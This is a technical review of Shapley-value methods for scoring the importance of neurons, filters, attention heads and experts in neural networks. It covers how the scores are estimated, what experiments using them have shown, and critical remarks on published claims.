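Shapley introduced the value in *A Value for n-Person Games* in 1953. Its use on neurons began in neuroscience. Researchers had long tried to locate functions in the brain by damaging one region and watching what the animal or patient could no longer do, a method with the same limitation as leave-one-out ablation. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates each element's contribution from experiments that damage several elements at once. They tried it on a computer model of a nervous system and on data from experiments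 that temporarily switched off parts of an animal's brain.

The following year, some of the same researchers applied the method to living worms and yeast in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005). They reanalysed earlier experiments on the roundworm *C. elegans*, in which a laser had destroyed different combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. V was how reliably the worms found the source of an attractive chemical. The experiments had covered only 31 of the 256 combinations, so Kaufman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical.

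A pair of neurons called ASE had the largest share for all four chemicals, which agreed with the original experimenters' conclusion. The ASH pair had a negative share, meaning worms would on average do better without it. Other experiments had connected ASH with avoiding toxic chemicals, so a negative share makes biological sense.

Their yeast data contain a real case much like the example of A, B and C. The researchers measured how well yeast survived ultraviolet light after losing various combinations of five genes. They then condensed the results into an approximate formula for survival, relative to normal yeast:

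RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1).

Each gene counts as 1 if intact and 0 if missing. The formula leaves out the fifth gene because its effect was very small. Each product in the formula is one of the simple games from the uniqueness proof, so splitting its coefficient equally among its genes, and then adding up each gene's shares, gives the Shapley values.

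| Gene | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| RAD18 | 1.00 | 0.425 |
| REV3 | 0.61 | 0.247 |
| RAD24 | 0.47 | 0.185 |
| ELG1 | 0.37 | 0.143 |
| Total | 2.45 | 1.000 |

The two columns rank the genes in the same order. However, the leave-one-out effects add up to almost two and a half times the survival to be explained, because a product such as REV3 × RAD24 × RAD18 counts in full toward the effect of each of its three genes.

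Silencing neurons one at a time can also give a different ranking from Shapley values. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, applied the 2004 method to a small network that played the video game Space Invaders. Silencing neuron 0 made little difference to the network's score, but that neuron had the highest Shapley value. Cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the neuron removes that connection along with ten others. The Shapley analysis also found a harmful connection into neuron 0, so one possible explanation is that silencing the neuron removed something useful and something harmful together.

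Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-neuron results biased, which is fair only if the aim is to divide credit. They also interpret a share of 80 points as 23% of the intact network's average score of 337. This assumes that a fully silenced network would score zero, though a program that picks moves at random scores 148 in this game.

The early versions of the method needed the measured or predicted performance of every coalition, which restricted them to small systems. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants without this requirement and applied them to artificial networks of up to 100 elements that controlled simulated agents searching for food.

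Engineers also used the Shapley value for pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller. Leon (2014), in *Optimizing neural network topology using Shapley value*, removed elements with low shares, several at a time if possible, and readjusted the network after each round. His test problems were tiny. According to Stier and colleagues, networks with at most four neurons in their hidden layer could solve all of them with more than 90% accuracy.

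Stier and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2018, turned to networks that classify images and text, treating the neurons of a single layer as the players. Pruning the neurons with the lowest Shapley values preserved performance better than pruning those with the smallest incoming weights, a common rule of thumb. Adamczewski and Park then used Shapley values to rank convolutional filters, again one layer at a time, in two image classifiers, LeNet-5 and VGG-16. The ranking was very similar to one from an unrelated method, which trains an "importance switch" for each filter while the rest of the network stays fixed.

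Researchers had been computing Shapley values for neurons for some time when Ghorbani and Zou published Neuron Shapley in 2020. One of their changes was to include filters from all layers as players at once. This matters because later layers can compensate for filters missing from earlier ones. If all the players come from layer 3, layer 7 is intact in every coalition and always compensates as far as it can for a missing layer 3 filter. When filters from both layers are players, many coalitions lack the layer 7 filters that would compensate, so the layer 3 filter gets credit for its contribution.

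The other big change was in scale, from 100 elements to 17,216. This required a new sampling algorithm, which focuses most of its sampling on neurons that might be among the most important.

The freedom to choose any V predates Ghorbani and Zou's work. Kaufman and colleagues had already computed separate shares for each chemical, and Stier and colleagues had written that any evaluation measure could serve. Ghorbani and Zou used that freedom much more widely.

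The reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Ghorbani and Zou's paper, disagreed somewhat about its originality. One wrote that ranking internal neurons by Shapley value was not new, since Leon, as well as Stier and colleagues, had already done it, and that the paper's novelty was limited in that respect. This reviewer considered the sampling algorithm the major contribution, but later accepted another reviewer's point that similar algorithms for Shapley values already existed. A third reviewer called the approach novel for pruning, but conceded after the discussion that neither of its two main tools was new. None of the three mentioned the lesion studies of 2004, which the paper does not cite either.

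## Estimating Shapley values in a network with thousands of neurons

Each extra neuron doubles the number of coalitions that an exact calculation of Shapley values has to evaluate. At a thousand evaluations a second, 30 neurons would take about 12 days and 60 neurons more than 36 million years. A faster exact method is unlikely to be found. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that the calculation is NP-hard unless V has some special structure, and nobody knows how to solve NP-hard problems quickly.

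### Sampling orders instead of coalitions

A Shapley value is an average over orders of the neurons, so Monte Carlo estimation can approximate it from a random sample of those orders. The researcher shuffles the neurons, ablates them one after another, and records how much V drops at each step. Each drop is a marginal contribution of the neuron just ablated, because ablating neurons in one order passes through the same coalitions as restoring them in the reverse order. Over many shuffles, the average drop from ablating a neuron approaches its Shapley value.

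One order takes up to 17,216 evaluations for the filters of Inception-v3, plus one for the intact network. Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation per evaluation by measuring accuracy on a random batch of 128 photographs instead of all 25,000, but this made the measurements noisier. One photograph in a batch accounts for 0.78 points of accuracy, while the average filter's share is about 0.004 points (74 points divided by 17,216). A typical filter's measured contributions are therefore mostly zeros, with an occasional jump up or down. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

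Plain sampling still works when there are fewer components. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", blocks of neurons that the model switches on selectively. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor. Doing the same for 17,216 components would take more than a year and a half at the same speed per evaluation.

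### The algorithm, step by step

Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, Truncated Multi Armed Bandit Shapley (TMAB-Shapley), reduces computation by cutting each order short once the network has stopped working and by no longer measuring filters whose rank is already clear. "Multi armed bandit" refers to the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown average payouts. Here each filter is a machine, each sampled marginal contribution is a payout, and the aim is to find the k filters with the highest average contributions.

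The user chooses V, the number k of top filters wanted, a performance threshold v_T, an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm also keeps a list, U, of filters that it still needs to measure. At the start, U contains every filter. Ghorbani and Zou's pseudocode then amounts to this:

1. Put all the filters in a random order and evaluate V for the intact network.
2. Ablate the filters in that order, measuring only those in U.
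3. For each filter in U, look at V just before its ablation. If V is already below v_T, record a drop of zero without running the network. Otherwise run the network without the filter and record the drop.
4. Update the filter's average drop, and the confidence interval around it.
5. Find the k-th largest average. Keep a filter in U only if its interval contains that value with more than ε to spare on each side.
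6. Stop if U is empty. Otherwise start again with a new order.

In step 3, the value of V just before an ablation may be missing. Plain sampling always has this value from the previous step, but an algorithm that skips filters may not, and the pseudocode does not specify how to get it. One reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper called the pseudocode "unclear and/or wrong" partly for this reason. Reusing the last recorded value would attribute drops caused by the skipped filters to the filter being measured. A safe fix is to run the network both before and after the ablation, but this can double the computation per measurement.

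The confidence interval in step 4 uses the empirical Bernstein bound. After t measurements with variance s², the interval extends on either side of the average by

w = √(2 ln(2/δ) s² / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)).

R is the range of drops that one ablation could cause. Ghorbani and Zou set it to 1 for every filter, which allows for a single ablation changing accuracy by 100 points. This is so cautious that, with δ = 0.05, the second term alone stays above 0.0001 (0.01 points of accuracy) until t reaches about 86,000, even for a filter whose ablation never changes accuracy.

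### How much the bandit saves

Ghorbani and Zou compared their algorithm, TMAB-Shapley, with plain Monte Carlo sampling on SqueezeNet, the face classifier with 2,976 filters, using ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05. Plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. TMAB-Shapley needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and on average 8.7% as many as plain sampling. The filters that needed the most samples had values close to the k-th largest (k was 100), because it takes many samples to narrow their confidence intervals enough to exclude that value.

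The two sets of estimates were nearly the same, with an R² of 0.975 and a rank correlation of 0.988 (1 is perfect agreement for both). This is closer agreement than the algorithm guarantees, since it is only designed to separate the top 100 neurons from the rest. Ghorbani and Zou think this means their error bounds are pessimistic. If so, plain sampling could also have stopped much earlier. The elevenfold saving holds under this particular bound, but it would probably be smaller if plain sampling had stopped once the estimates settled down.

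The run on Inception-v3 was much shorter, at 3,000 orders, and each order gives at most one sample per filter. With the appendix's δ of 0.1, w is at least 0.23 points after 3,000 samples. The filter ranked k-th leaves U only when its w falls to 0.01 points, which takes about 70,000 samples, so the run cannot have met the stopping rule as printed. Its ranking may still be good, given how well the estimates agreed on SqueezeNet, but the confidence intervals do not establish that.

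### What truncation saves and what it distorts

The other saving comes from the threshold v_T. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in 100 random orders and found that Inception-v3 broke down by the time it had lost around 10% of them. Skipping the evaluations after that point saves about nine-tenths of them. SqueezeNet broke down after losing around 20%, which implies a saving of about four-fifths.

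With truncation, most orders on Inception-v3 ended before 1,500 filters had been removed. Over 3,000 orders, that is about 4.5 million evaluations, although the figure in the paper is 45 million. With 128 photographs per evaluation, the total is about 576 million passes through the network, only a third more than the 430 million needed to score every filter by leave-one-out over 25,000 photographs. The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou's published code runs many orders in parallel, and a separate script combines the results and updates the list of filters that need more samples.

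Truncation also means that the algorithm measures a filter's contribution only when the filter comes early enough in the order, which happens less than 9% of the time. In 3,000 orders, that gives about 260 measurements per filter, and the algorithm fills in the rest as zeros.

Those zeros are harmless only if removing more filters wouldn't lower accuracy any further. Otherwise, they introduce a bias that more sampling won't remove. One appendix gives a threshold of 20% for Inception-v3 and another gives 10%. If an order stops just below 20%, the recorded drops add up to about 54 points instead of 74, so more than a quarter of the credit is missing. The filters that lose credit are those that still help a badly damaged network, and they may not be the ones that matter most in an intact network.

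Truncation can bias the estimates even when performance has fallen to zero, because further ablations may raise it again. In the earlier example of two neurons, V is 1 if both or neither are intact, and 0 if only one is. Both Shapley values are zero, because the second ablation undoes the damage of the first. A truncated run stops after the first ablation and records zero for the second neuron. Averaged over the two possible orders, each neuron's estimate is then 1/2.

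*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) applies a more extreme version of the same idea to whole layers, removing at most four at a time. It leaves small coalitions out of the average instead of counting their contributions as zero. The paper acknowledges that this makes the values too high, but states that the order of the layers remains accurate. That is plausible if all layers contribute almost nothing to small coalitions, but the order could be wrong if a layer matters mainly when many others are missing.

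### The reviewers' objections

Ghorbani and Zou's reviewers liked the bandit idea but wanted more evidence for it. The meta-reviewer noted "weak but unanimous support" and asked for more comparison with other methods. One reviewer was not convinced that the algorithm beat plain Monte Carlo, which has known error bounds. The paper gave no regret bound (a limit on how much a bandit algorithm loses through bad choices), and its chart of samples per filter did not prove that the algorithm used fewer samples in total. The reviewer also asked whether the loop always ends.

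The algorithm ends because the filters in U keep receiving samples and their intervals eventually shrink below the tolerance. The final paper also gives the total, at least for SqueezeNet, since 8.7% of the samples on average means 8.7% in total. But a sample may need two evaluations once the algorithm starts skipping filters, so the saving in computation could be smaller.

The final paper still has no regret bound, nor does it limit the chance of picking the wrong filters, which would be a more useful guarantee. Its δ applies to each interval separately. If each of 17,216 intervals may miss the true value with probability 0.1, as many as 1,700 could be wrong at once without violating the bound. *SHAP@k* (2023), which selects among a model's input features, later gave a guarantee for the whole selection. With probability at least 1 − δ, no selected feature's value is more than ε below the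 k-th largest, and no rejected feature's value is more than ε above it.

Another reviewer asked for a comparison with existing Shapley approximations such as KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP. The final paper compares Neuron Shapley only with a gradient-based score and some simpler rules. It argues that methods built for input features would have to treat one layer at a time as the input and would miss interactions between layers. This is a fair objection to methods that depend on a network's layered structure, but not to KernelSHAP, which needs only the values of V for a sample of coalitions and could treat all the filters as players at once.

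*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses Ghorbani and Zou's combination of Monte Carlo and a bandit to find important neurons in networks that learn one task after another. Kolpaczki and colleagues found that the best algorithms for estimating every value were not always the best at finding the top k, which is a reason to treat that search as a separate problem. The accuracy of a ranking depends on the error in the difference between two players' estimates. If an unusual sample raises both estimates by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so it helps to measure competing players under the same conditions.

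### Getting more from each evaluation

When neurons are ablated in a sampled order, each evaluation of V helps score only two of them, the one ablated just before it and the one ablated just after. KernelSHAP and its successors use each evaluation to score all the neurons. They predict V(S) by adding up one number for each neuron in S, and choose the numbers that fit best. If the fit covers every coalition, weights the coalition sizes in a particular way, and is exact for the empty and complete coalitions, those numbers are the Shapley values. In practice, researchers fit only a sample of coalitions and get an approximation.

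A sum of separate scores can't represent how neurons work together or replace each other. *SPEX* (2025) looks for these interactions, assuming that only a few of them matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched the accuracy of SPEX's predictions with about a tenth as many runs of the model. It also assumes that an important interaction usually contains important smaller ones. In its two test tasks, over 80% of the relevant smaller interactions were important.

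ProxySPEX evaluates the model on random coalitions and trains a cheap substitute, or proxy, to predict the results. The proxy consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. The method then rewrites the proxy as a sum of interaction terms. Each group of players T has a coefficient F(T), which counts positively in coalitions containing an even number of T's members and negatively in the others. The Shapley values follow directly:

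φᵢ = −2 Σ F(T) / |T|, summed over the groups T that contain i and have an odd number of members.

In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, where the network needs C and at least one of A and B, the coefficient is −3/8 for C alone and 1/8 for all three together. C's Shapley value is therefore −2 × (−3/8 + 1/24) = 2/3, as before.

Butler and colleagues tried this on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history as V. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time and set the ablated heads' outputs to zero. When they used the results to choose which heads to keep, the reduced model was more accurate on new questions than models whose heads were chosen by a linear fit or as the best of 5,000 random selections. In a later summary, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that heads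 in early layers acted largely independently, while interactions mattered more in later layers and were mostly between heads in the same layer.

Interactions may not be worth modeling if the goal is only to find a few important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a linear fit to search all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for the five that mattered most for arithmetic word problems. With 300 evaluations, it did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. However, ProxySPEX had far fewer evaluations here than in its original experiments, which used 5,000 for a search of that size.

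A proxy's Shapley values are exact for the proxy but not for the network. If decision trees can't reproduce V, the error remains no matter how many coalitions the researcher evaluates. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) use the proxy only to choose which interactions to include, then fit those interactions to the real data. The estimates from their method, OddSHAP, approach the true values as the number of evaluations grows.

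It also evaluates every sampled coalition S together with its complement, the coalition of all the players missing from S. Fumagalli and colleagues show why this common trick works. Shapley values depend only on the differences between V(S) and V(complement of S), so anything the two values have in common is irrelevant. In the extreme case of the pair of neurons that work only if both or neither are intact, V is the same for every coalition and its complement, so both Shapley values are zero.

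The benchmark covered eight tasks and eleven methods. The table gives the mean squared error on two of the tasks, with about 100 evaluations per player, and the average rank over all eight.

| Method | Image classifier, 16 players | Crime data, 101 players | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders | 0.00012 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| Tree proxy alone | 0.000046 | 5.3 | 5.00 |
| Linear fit (LeverageSHAP) | 0.000035 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
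| Tree proxy with correction (RegressionMSR) | 0.000010 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

Sampling orders, the basis of Neuron Shapley, did considerably worse than the best regression methods. The uncorrected proxy was less accurate than sampling orders on three of the eight tasks. OddSHAP had the best average rank, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two tasks that involved deep networks.

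The players in this benchmark were all input features, never more than 101 of them, so the advantage might not carry over to the filters of a large network. OddSHAP samples all coalition sizes equally often, so about 90% of its coalitions would lack more than a tenth of the filters. Inception-v3 barely works with that many filters missing, so most of the evaluations would return almost the same number. Truncated sampling avoids those evaluations. OddSHAP's running time also grows with the cube of the number of coalitions, unless the user limits how many interactions it fits.

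For very large games, the main obstacle is still the number of samples needed. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis that used Shapley values for pruning, found the estimates satisfactory only with many samples.

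## What Shapley scores have shown in trained networks

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou tested their scores by ablating the highest-scoring filters together and measuring how much worse the network performed. This test shows whether the top-ranked filters matter as a group, but not whether any single filter's score is accurate.

### A few critical filters

In the main experiment, V was the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the Shapley values on 25,000 photographs and tested the effect of ablation on 25,000 others.

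| Filters ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 at random | No change |
| Top 10 by Shapley value | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | Chance level |

Ablating the top 30 filters therefore does as much damage as ablating about 1,700 at random.

However, 20 random filters are an easy control to beat. Removing almost any 20 filters makes no difference, so a ranking only has to be fairly good at finding the exceptions. One of Ghorbani and Zou's reviewers said their "biggest qualm" was the lack of comparisons with other importance measures, especially those designed for pruning. For whole-network accuracy, the final paper compares Shapley scores with one other measure, a gradient-based score called conductance.

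Other researchers have since found critical neurons in language models without using Shapley values. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking three neurons, out of more than 1.1 billion, caused a 72-billion-parameter model to collapse completely. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a similar collapse in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the ablation of a few "keystone" neurons. When neurons were ablated at random, accuracy did not fall to zero on all four benchmarks until nearly 10% of them had been removed. Ablating the same number of neurons as the keystone set, but choosing those with the largest weights, lowered accuracy by only 4 to 20 points. There is therefore good evidence that some networks depend on a tiny fraction of their neurons, but much less evidence that Shapley values are needed to find them.

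To see what the critical filters respond to, Ghorbani and Zou also collected the photographs that activated each one most strongly, and generated artificial images by adjusting pixels until the filter responded strongly. In early layers, critical filters distinguished white from black, or vertical stripes from smooth surfaces. In later layers, they responded to how colourful or crowded a picture was. More of the top 100 filters were in early layers, which makes sense if every class depends on the simple patterns detected there.

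### Filters that matter for one class

To find filters specific to one class, Ghorbani and Zou changed V to the network's recall on that class. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then looked for the 100 most important among the rest. They report results for the carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell classes.

In each case, ablating the top 40 filters sharply reduced recall on the class but left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, recall fell to 20% after ten filters were removed and 8% after twenty. Class-specific filters were more common in deeper layers. One of the most important filters for zebras responded to diagonal stripes. One for dumbbells responded to dumbbell shapes, and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them. Attribution can thus reveal that a network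 relies on an object's context as well as the object itself.

The lack of damage to other classes is less surprising given that the researchers had already excluded more than 3,400 filters that mattered for overall accuracy. The evidence that these filters matter for their class also comes from few photographs. Each class had 25 for estimating the scores and 25 for testing, so a recall of 8% means that the network still recognised two of the 25 carousels in the test photographs.

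Ghorbani and Zou compared their Shapley ranking of filters with random selection and three simple scores: the size of a filter's weights, the size of its activations, and its leave-one-out effect. Shapley values were generally better at finding filters whose removal lowered recall. One reviewer called these baselines "rather weak", since one was random and two ignored what later layers do with a filter's output.

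Leave-one-out is the most serious of these alternatives, but it was probably at a disadvantage. With 25 photographs, recall can change only in steps of four percentage points. If Ghorbani and Zou used the same 25 photographs for the leave-one-out scores, most filters would have tied at exactly zero and been ranked arbitrarily. The Shapley estimate averages many measurements per filter, often in a network already missing other filters, where removing one more is more likely to change a prediction. Some of its advantage may therefore come from more measurements rather than from accounting for interactions. A test with thousands of photographs per class would help separate the two explanations.

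### Repairing a biased classifier

Since filters with negative Shapley values lower V on average, removing them might improve the network. Ghorbani and Zou tried this on their SqueezeNet classifier of male and female faces, which was trained on celebrity photographs and was much less accurate on black women than on other people. For V they used accuracy on PPB, a set of faces that they describe as having equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men. They estimated the scores on half of the set and tested on the other half.

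Ablating the filters with the most negative Shapley values, without retraining, raised accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy on PPB from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on white women also rose substantially. Accuracy on the original celebrity photographs fell only a little.

These averages suggest that the repair also made the network less accurate for men. If the four groups are equally large, a gain of 27.2 points for black women raises the average by 6.8 points, which is the entire improvement. Since white women gained too, men must have lost about as much as white women gained. A modest difference in group sizes would change this calculation, so it is not conclusive. But a loss for men is what one would expect if the ablation mainly made the network more likely to answer "female". That could be worthwhile, but it would not be the same as removing a faulty detector.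 A reviewer asked what the unfair filters responded to, but the final paper describes only the filters that matter most for the network's ordinary accuracy, which respond to things like skin colour, background colour, face angle and the amount of hair.

### Removing the filters that an attack uses

An adversarial attack makes a network mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. Ghorbani and Zou tried to make Inception-v3 give a randomly chosen wrong label by adjusting the pixels in 30 small steps, changing no colour value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. To find the filters responsible, they set V to the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on clean images.

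Ablating the 16 filters with the highest scores reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%, but the network recognised many of the attacker's altered images.

The rank correlation between these scores and the scores for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3, so the two choices of V produced quite different rankings. The correlation was positive even though V subtracts clean accuracy, which suggests that filters that matter for accuracy also tend to help the attacker, who needs a working network to produce the chosen wrong label.

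The repair did not make the network secure. Ghorbani and Zou concede that someone who knows which filters were removed can design a new attack that works. Two reviewers asked whether the experiment had reused images made to fool the original network. One said the result would then be much less surprising, and called robustness against a specific attack "practically useless". The final paper says only that the modified network resists the "original" adversary. Such an attack depends on fine details of one network, so altering the network in other ways might also stop it. Ablating 16 other filters with a similar effect on clean accuracy would be a useful control.

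The evidence is somewhat better for protection against attacks designed on other networks, whose success rate fell by 37% on average. Ghorbani and Zou call these black-box attacks. A reviewer objected that a black-box attacker can normally send images to the network and see its answers, which the experiment did not appear to allow. The 16 filters therefore help explain how certain altered images fooled this network, but removing them does not make it safe from attacks in general.

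### Protecting filters instead of removing them

Shapley scores can also identify filters worth keeping. A network that learns tasks in sequence tends to forget the old ones because training overwrites the weights they depend on. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* prevents this by scoring the filters after each task, freezing the weights of the most important ones, and training the rest on the next task.

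The experiments used ResNet-18, an image classifier. One divided the 100 classes of the image dataset CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and told the network which task each test image belonged to. When each task could claim half of the filters, average accuracy was 79.8% with Shapley scores and 64.0% with Winning SubNetwork, another method that protects part of the network for each task. When each task could claim only 3%, the figures were 71.7% and 59.7%. Neither method lost any accuracy on earlier tasks, so the difference comes from how well the protected parts worked. This is encouraging for Shapley scores, although the two methods may differ in more than how they choose neurons. A more direct comparison would be to choose which filters to freeze by their leave-one-out effect and keep everything else the same.

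### How training changes the scores

Some networks may depend on fewer filters than others because of how they were trained. Ghorbani and Zou expected dropout to make filters less dependent on each other. They trained a second SqueezeNet with half of the filters off at each training step. Its accuracy on test images was 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for the first.

Shapley values in the dropout network were more concentrated around zero, and removing its highest-scoring filters did less damage. The network also kept working after almost half of its filters were removed, starting with the lowest-scoring. This fits the idea that dropout encourages a network to keep spare copies, which then share the credit. Even so, removing the top 30 filters destroyed the network's performance.

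Other training methods have the opposite effect. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, in some runs using regularisation that penalised large weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the absolute value of each weight and pushes many weights to almost zero. An L2 penalty is proportional to the square of each weight and mainly discourages very large ones. The researchers trained each type of network ten times and scored the hidden neurons by Shapley value, using zero as the baseline.

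In networks with 200 hidden neurons, they ablated either the 40 neurons with the highest scores or the other 160:

| Training | Without the top 40 | Without the bottom 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | Accuracy falls to chance level | No effect |
| No penalty | Accuracy falls to 50% | Slight decrease |

A network trained with a penalty could do the whole task with a fifth of its neurons. Without a penalty, the task was spread across more neurons, and the network was more robust to losing its best ones. Individual neurons in the unpenalised networks sometimes helped the network recognise certain digits but made it worse at recognising others. Networks trained with an L1 penalty instead developed a few hub neurons that contributed to recognising many digits.

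Dixit and colleagues measured this concentration with an index based on entropy. If cᵢ is the Shapley value of neuron i and N is the number of neurons, then

pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ² and D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N.

D is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and 0 if only one contributes. If 40 of 200 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing, D would be about 0.70. In the experiments, D decreased as networks grew, and it was lower with a penalty than without. Among the digits, D was lowest for 1, which is usually a single straight line, and highest for 9. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, depended on similar sets of neurons.

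Dixit and colleagues used the same networks to test weight size, one of the simple scores that Neuron Shapley had outperformed in Inception-v3. They compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. In networks trained without a penalty, the two measures had almost no correlation up to about 50 hidden neurons, roughly the number needed to do the task well, but the correlation rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially L1, the correlation was high at every network size.

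Weight size can therefore be a reasonable guide to importance in some networks. An L1 penalty shrinks weights that do not help, so the neurons that still have large weights are likely to be useful. In a small network trained without a penalty, there is no such pressure and nearly every neuron contributes. A score that is quick to compute may therefore work well on one network and fail on another with the same structure, depending on how each was trained.

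### Scores for every pixel

V can be more than one number. Dixit and colleagues also studied a network with 1,987 filters that generates images of artificial faces. They treated every colour value of every pixel as a separate V, so each filter has a picture of Shapley values showing where it adds to or subtracts from the image. Filters in the first layer contributed to large features of the face and those in later layers to edges and textures. In the last layer, three filters produced red, green and blue.

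The researchers then grouped filters with similar contributions and set the outputs of a group to zero. Removing a group responsible for brown hair made the generated people blond, and removing one for blond hair made them brunette. Removing the filters for teeth turned an open smile into a closed one. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth again left the mouth looking natural, but a dark shape appeared around the eyes.

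With a group missing, the generator still produced a face, usually a plausible one, so removing the "brown hair" group changed the hair to another colour instead of leaving a gap.

### The experts of Mixtral

The largest network in the study was Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each of its 32 layers. For each token, a small routing network chooses two experts in each layer. An expert is far larger than a neuron. The model has 56 billion parameters and 256 experts, so each expert could have up to about 200 million weights. An expert's score does not show which of its neurons matter.

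Dixit and colleagues calculated the experts' Shapley values for addition, subtraction, multiplication, naming capital cities and identifying five languages. To save computation, they used a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight. Experts in the first six layers tended to matter for all of these tasks. In later layers, the experts that mattered for one kind of arithmetic also mattered for the others, but not for languages or capitals. The middle layers contributed most to arithmetic, while the first and last layers contributed most to naming capitals.

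One expert in the first layer stood out in every domain. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 points, from 87.8%, while removing all seven other experts in that layer made no significant difference.

The researchers then used the ranking from the arithmetic tasks to test the model on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The intact model solved about 65% of them.

| Experts removed | Effect on GSM8K accuracy |
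|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 1 | Slight increase |
| Lowest-scoring 5 | Falls by 4 points on average |
| Lowest-scoring 70 | Falls by 14 points |
| Highest-scoring 1 | Falls by about as much as without the lowest 70 |
| Highest-scoring 40 | Falls to zero |

The two ends of the ranking clearly differ, but removing only five supposedly unimportant experts still lowered the score by 4 points, so the ranking did not transfer perfectly to the word problems. This is not very surprising, since adding seven-digit numbers does not involve understanding a story. Shapley values measured on the word problems might have identified more experts that the model could do without. Dixit and colleagues conclude that many experts are redundant, which is plausible, although the 14 points lost, out of 65, are more than a fifth of the correct answers.

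### Attention heads and memory

The best test of Shapley-style scores against another method in a language model comes from *CoKV* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used the scores to save memory. As a language model processes text, it stores information about earlier tokens for its attention heads to look up. This store, the KV cache, becomes very large for long documents. *CoKV* used the scores to decide which heads most need a large share of it.

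Sun and colleagues treated each group of four heads that share a cache as a player, which gives 256 players in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. V was the model's accuracy on a task when some groups could look up only the last eight tokens. This is milder than full ablation because the heads still work on recent text. The researchers sampled only coalitions of 32, 64, 96 and 128 groups, rather than coalitions of every size. A group's score, which they call the sliced Shapley value, is the average of V(S) minus V of the complement over the sampled coalitions S that contain the group. It needs fewer measurements than the full Shapley value, but because the sizes are restricted, the scores no longer have to add up to the model's performance.

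They compared it with HeadKV, which scores each head separately by how well it retrieves and reasons about relevant text. The table shows how restricting 16 groups to recent tokens affects scores on three of the 16 test datasets, all of which involve answering questions. Higher scores are better.

| Restricted groups | Qasper | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 45.2 | 91.0 |
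| 16 at random | 28.5 | 44.9 | 91.1 |
| Top 16 by HeadKV | 13.0 | 34.2 | 87.9 |
| Top 16 by sliced Shapley value | 9.5 | 10.2 | 71.2 |
| Bottom 16 by HeadKV | 14.4 | 31.4 | 91.0 |
| Bottom 16 by sliced Shapley value | 33.8 | 49.3 | 91.5 |

The sliced Shapley value was better at finding both important and unimportant groups. Restricting the 16 groups it ranked lowest slightly improved the model's average performance across all 16 datasets, which suggests that some heads hurt performance by attending to older text. Sun and colleagues also used the scores to allocate the cache. When each group kept an average of 128 tokens, or 1.6% of the full cache, the model retained 97.3% of its performance.

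HeadKV was a weak baseline in this test. On Qasper and HotpotQA, restricting the groups it ranked lowest did much more damage than restricting random ones. HeadKV also uses the same scores for every task, whereas Sun and colleagues computed theirs from task examples, using 15% of each dataset. Part of the improvement may come from this tailoring. A leave-one-out ranking based on the same examples would show how much of the improvement depends on measuring groups of heads together.

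### When a "Shapley" score doesn't measure performance

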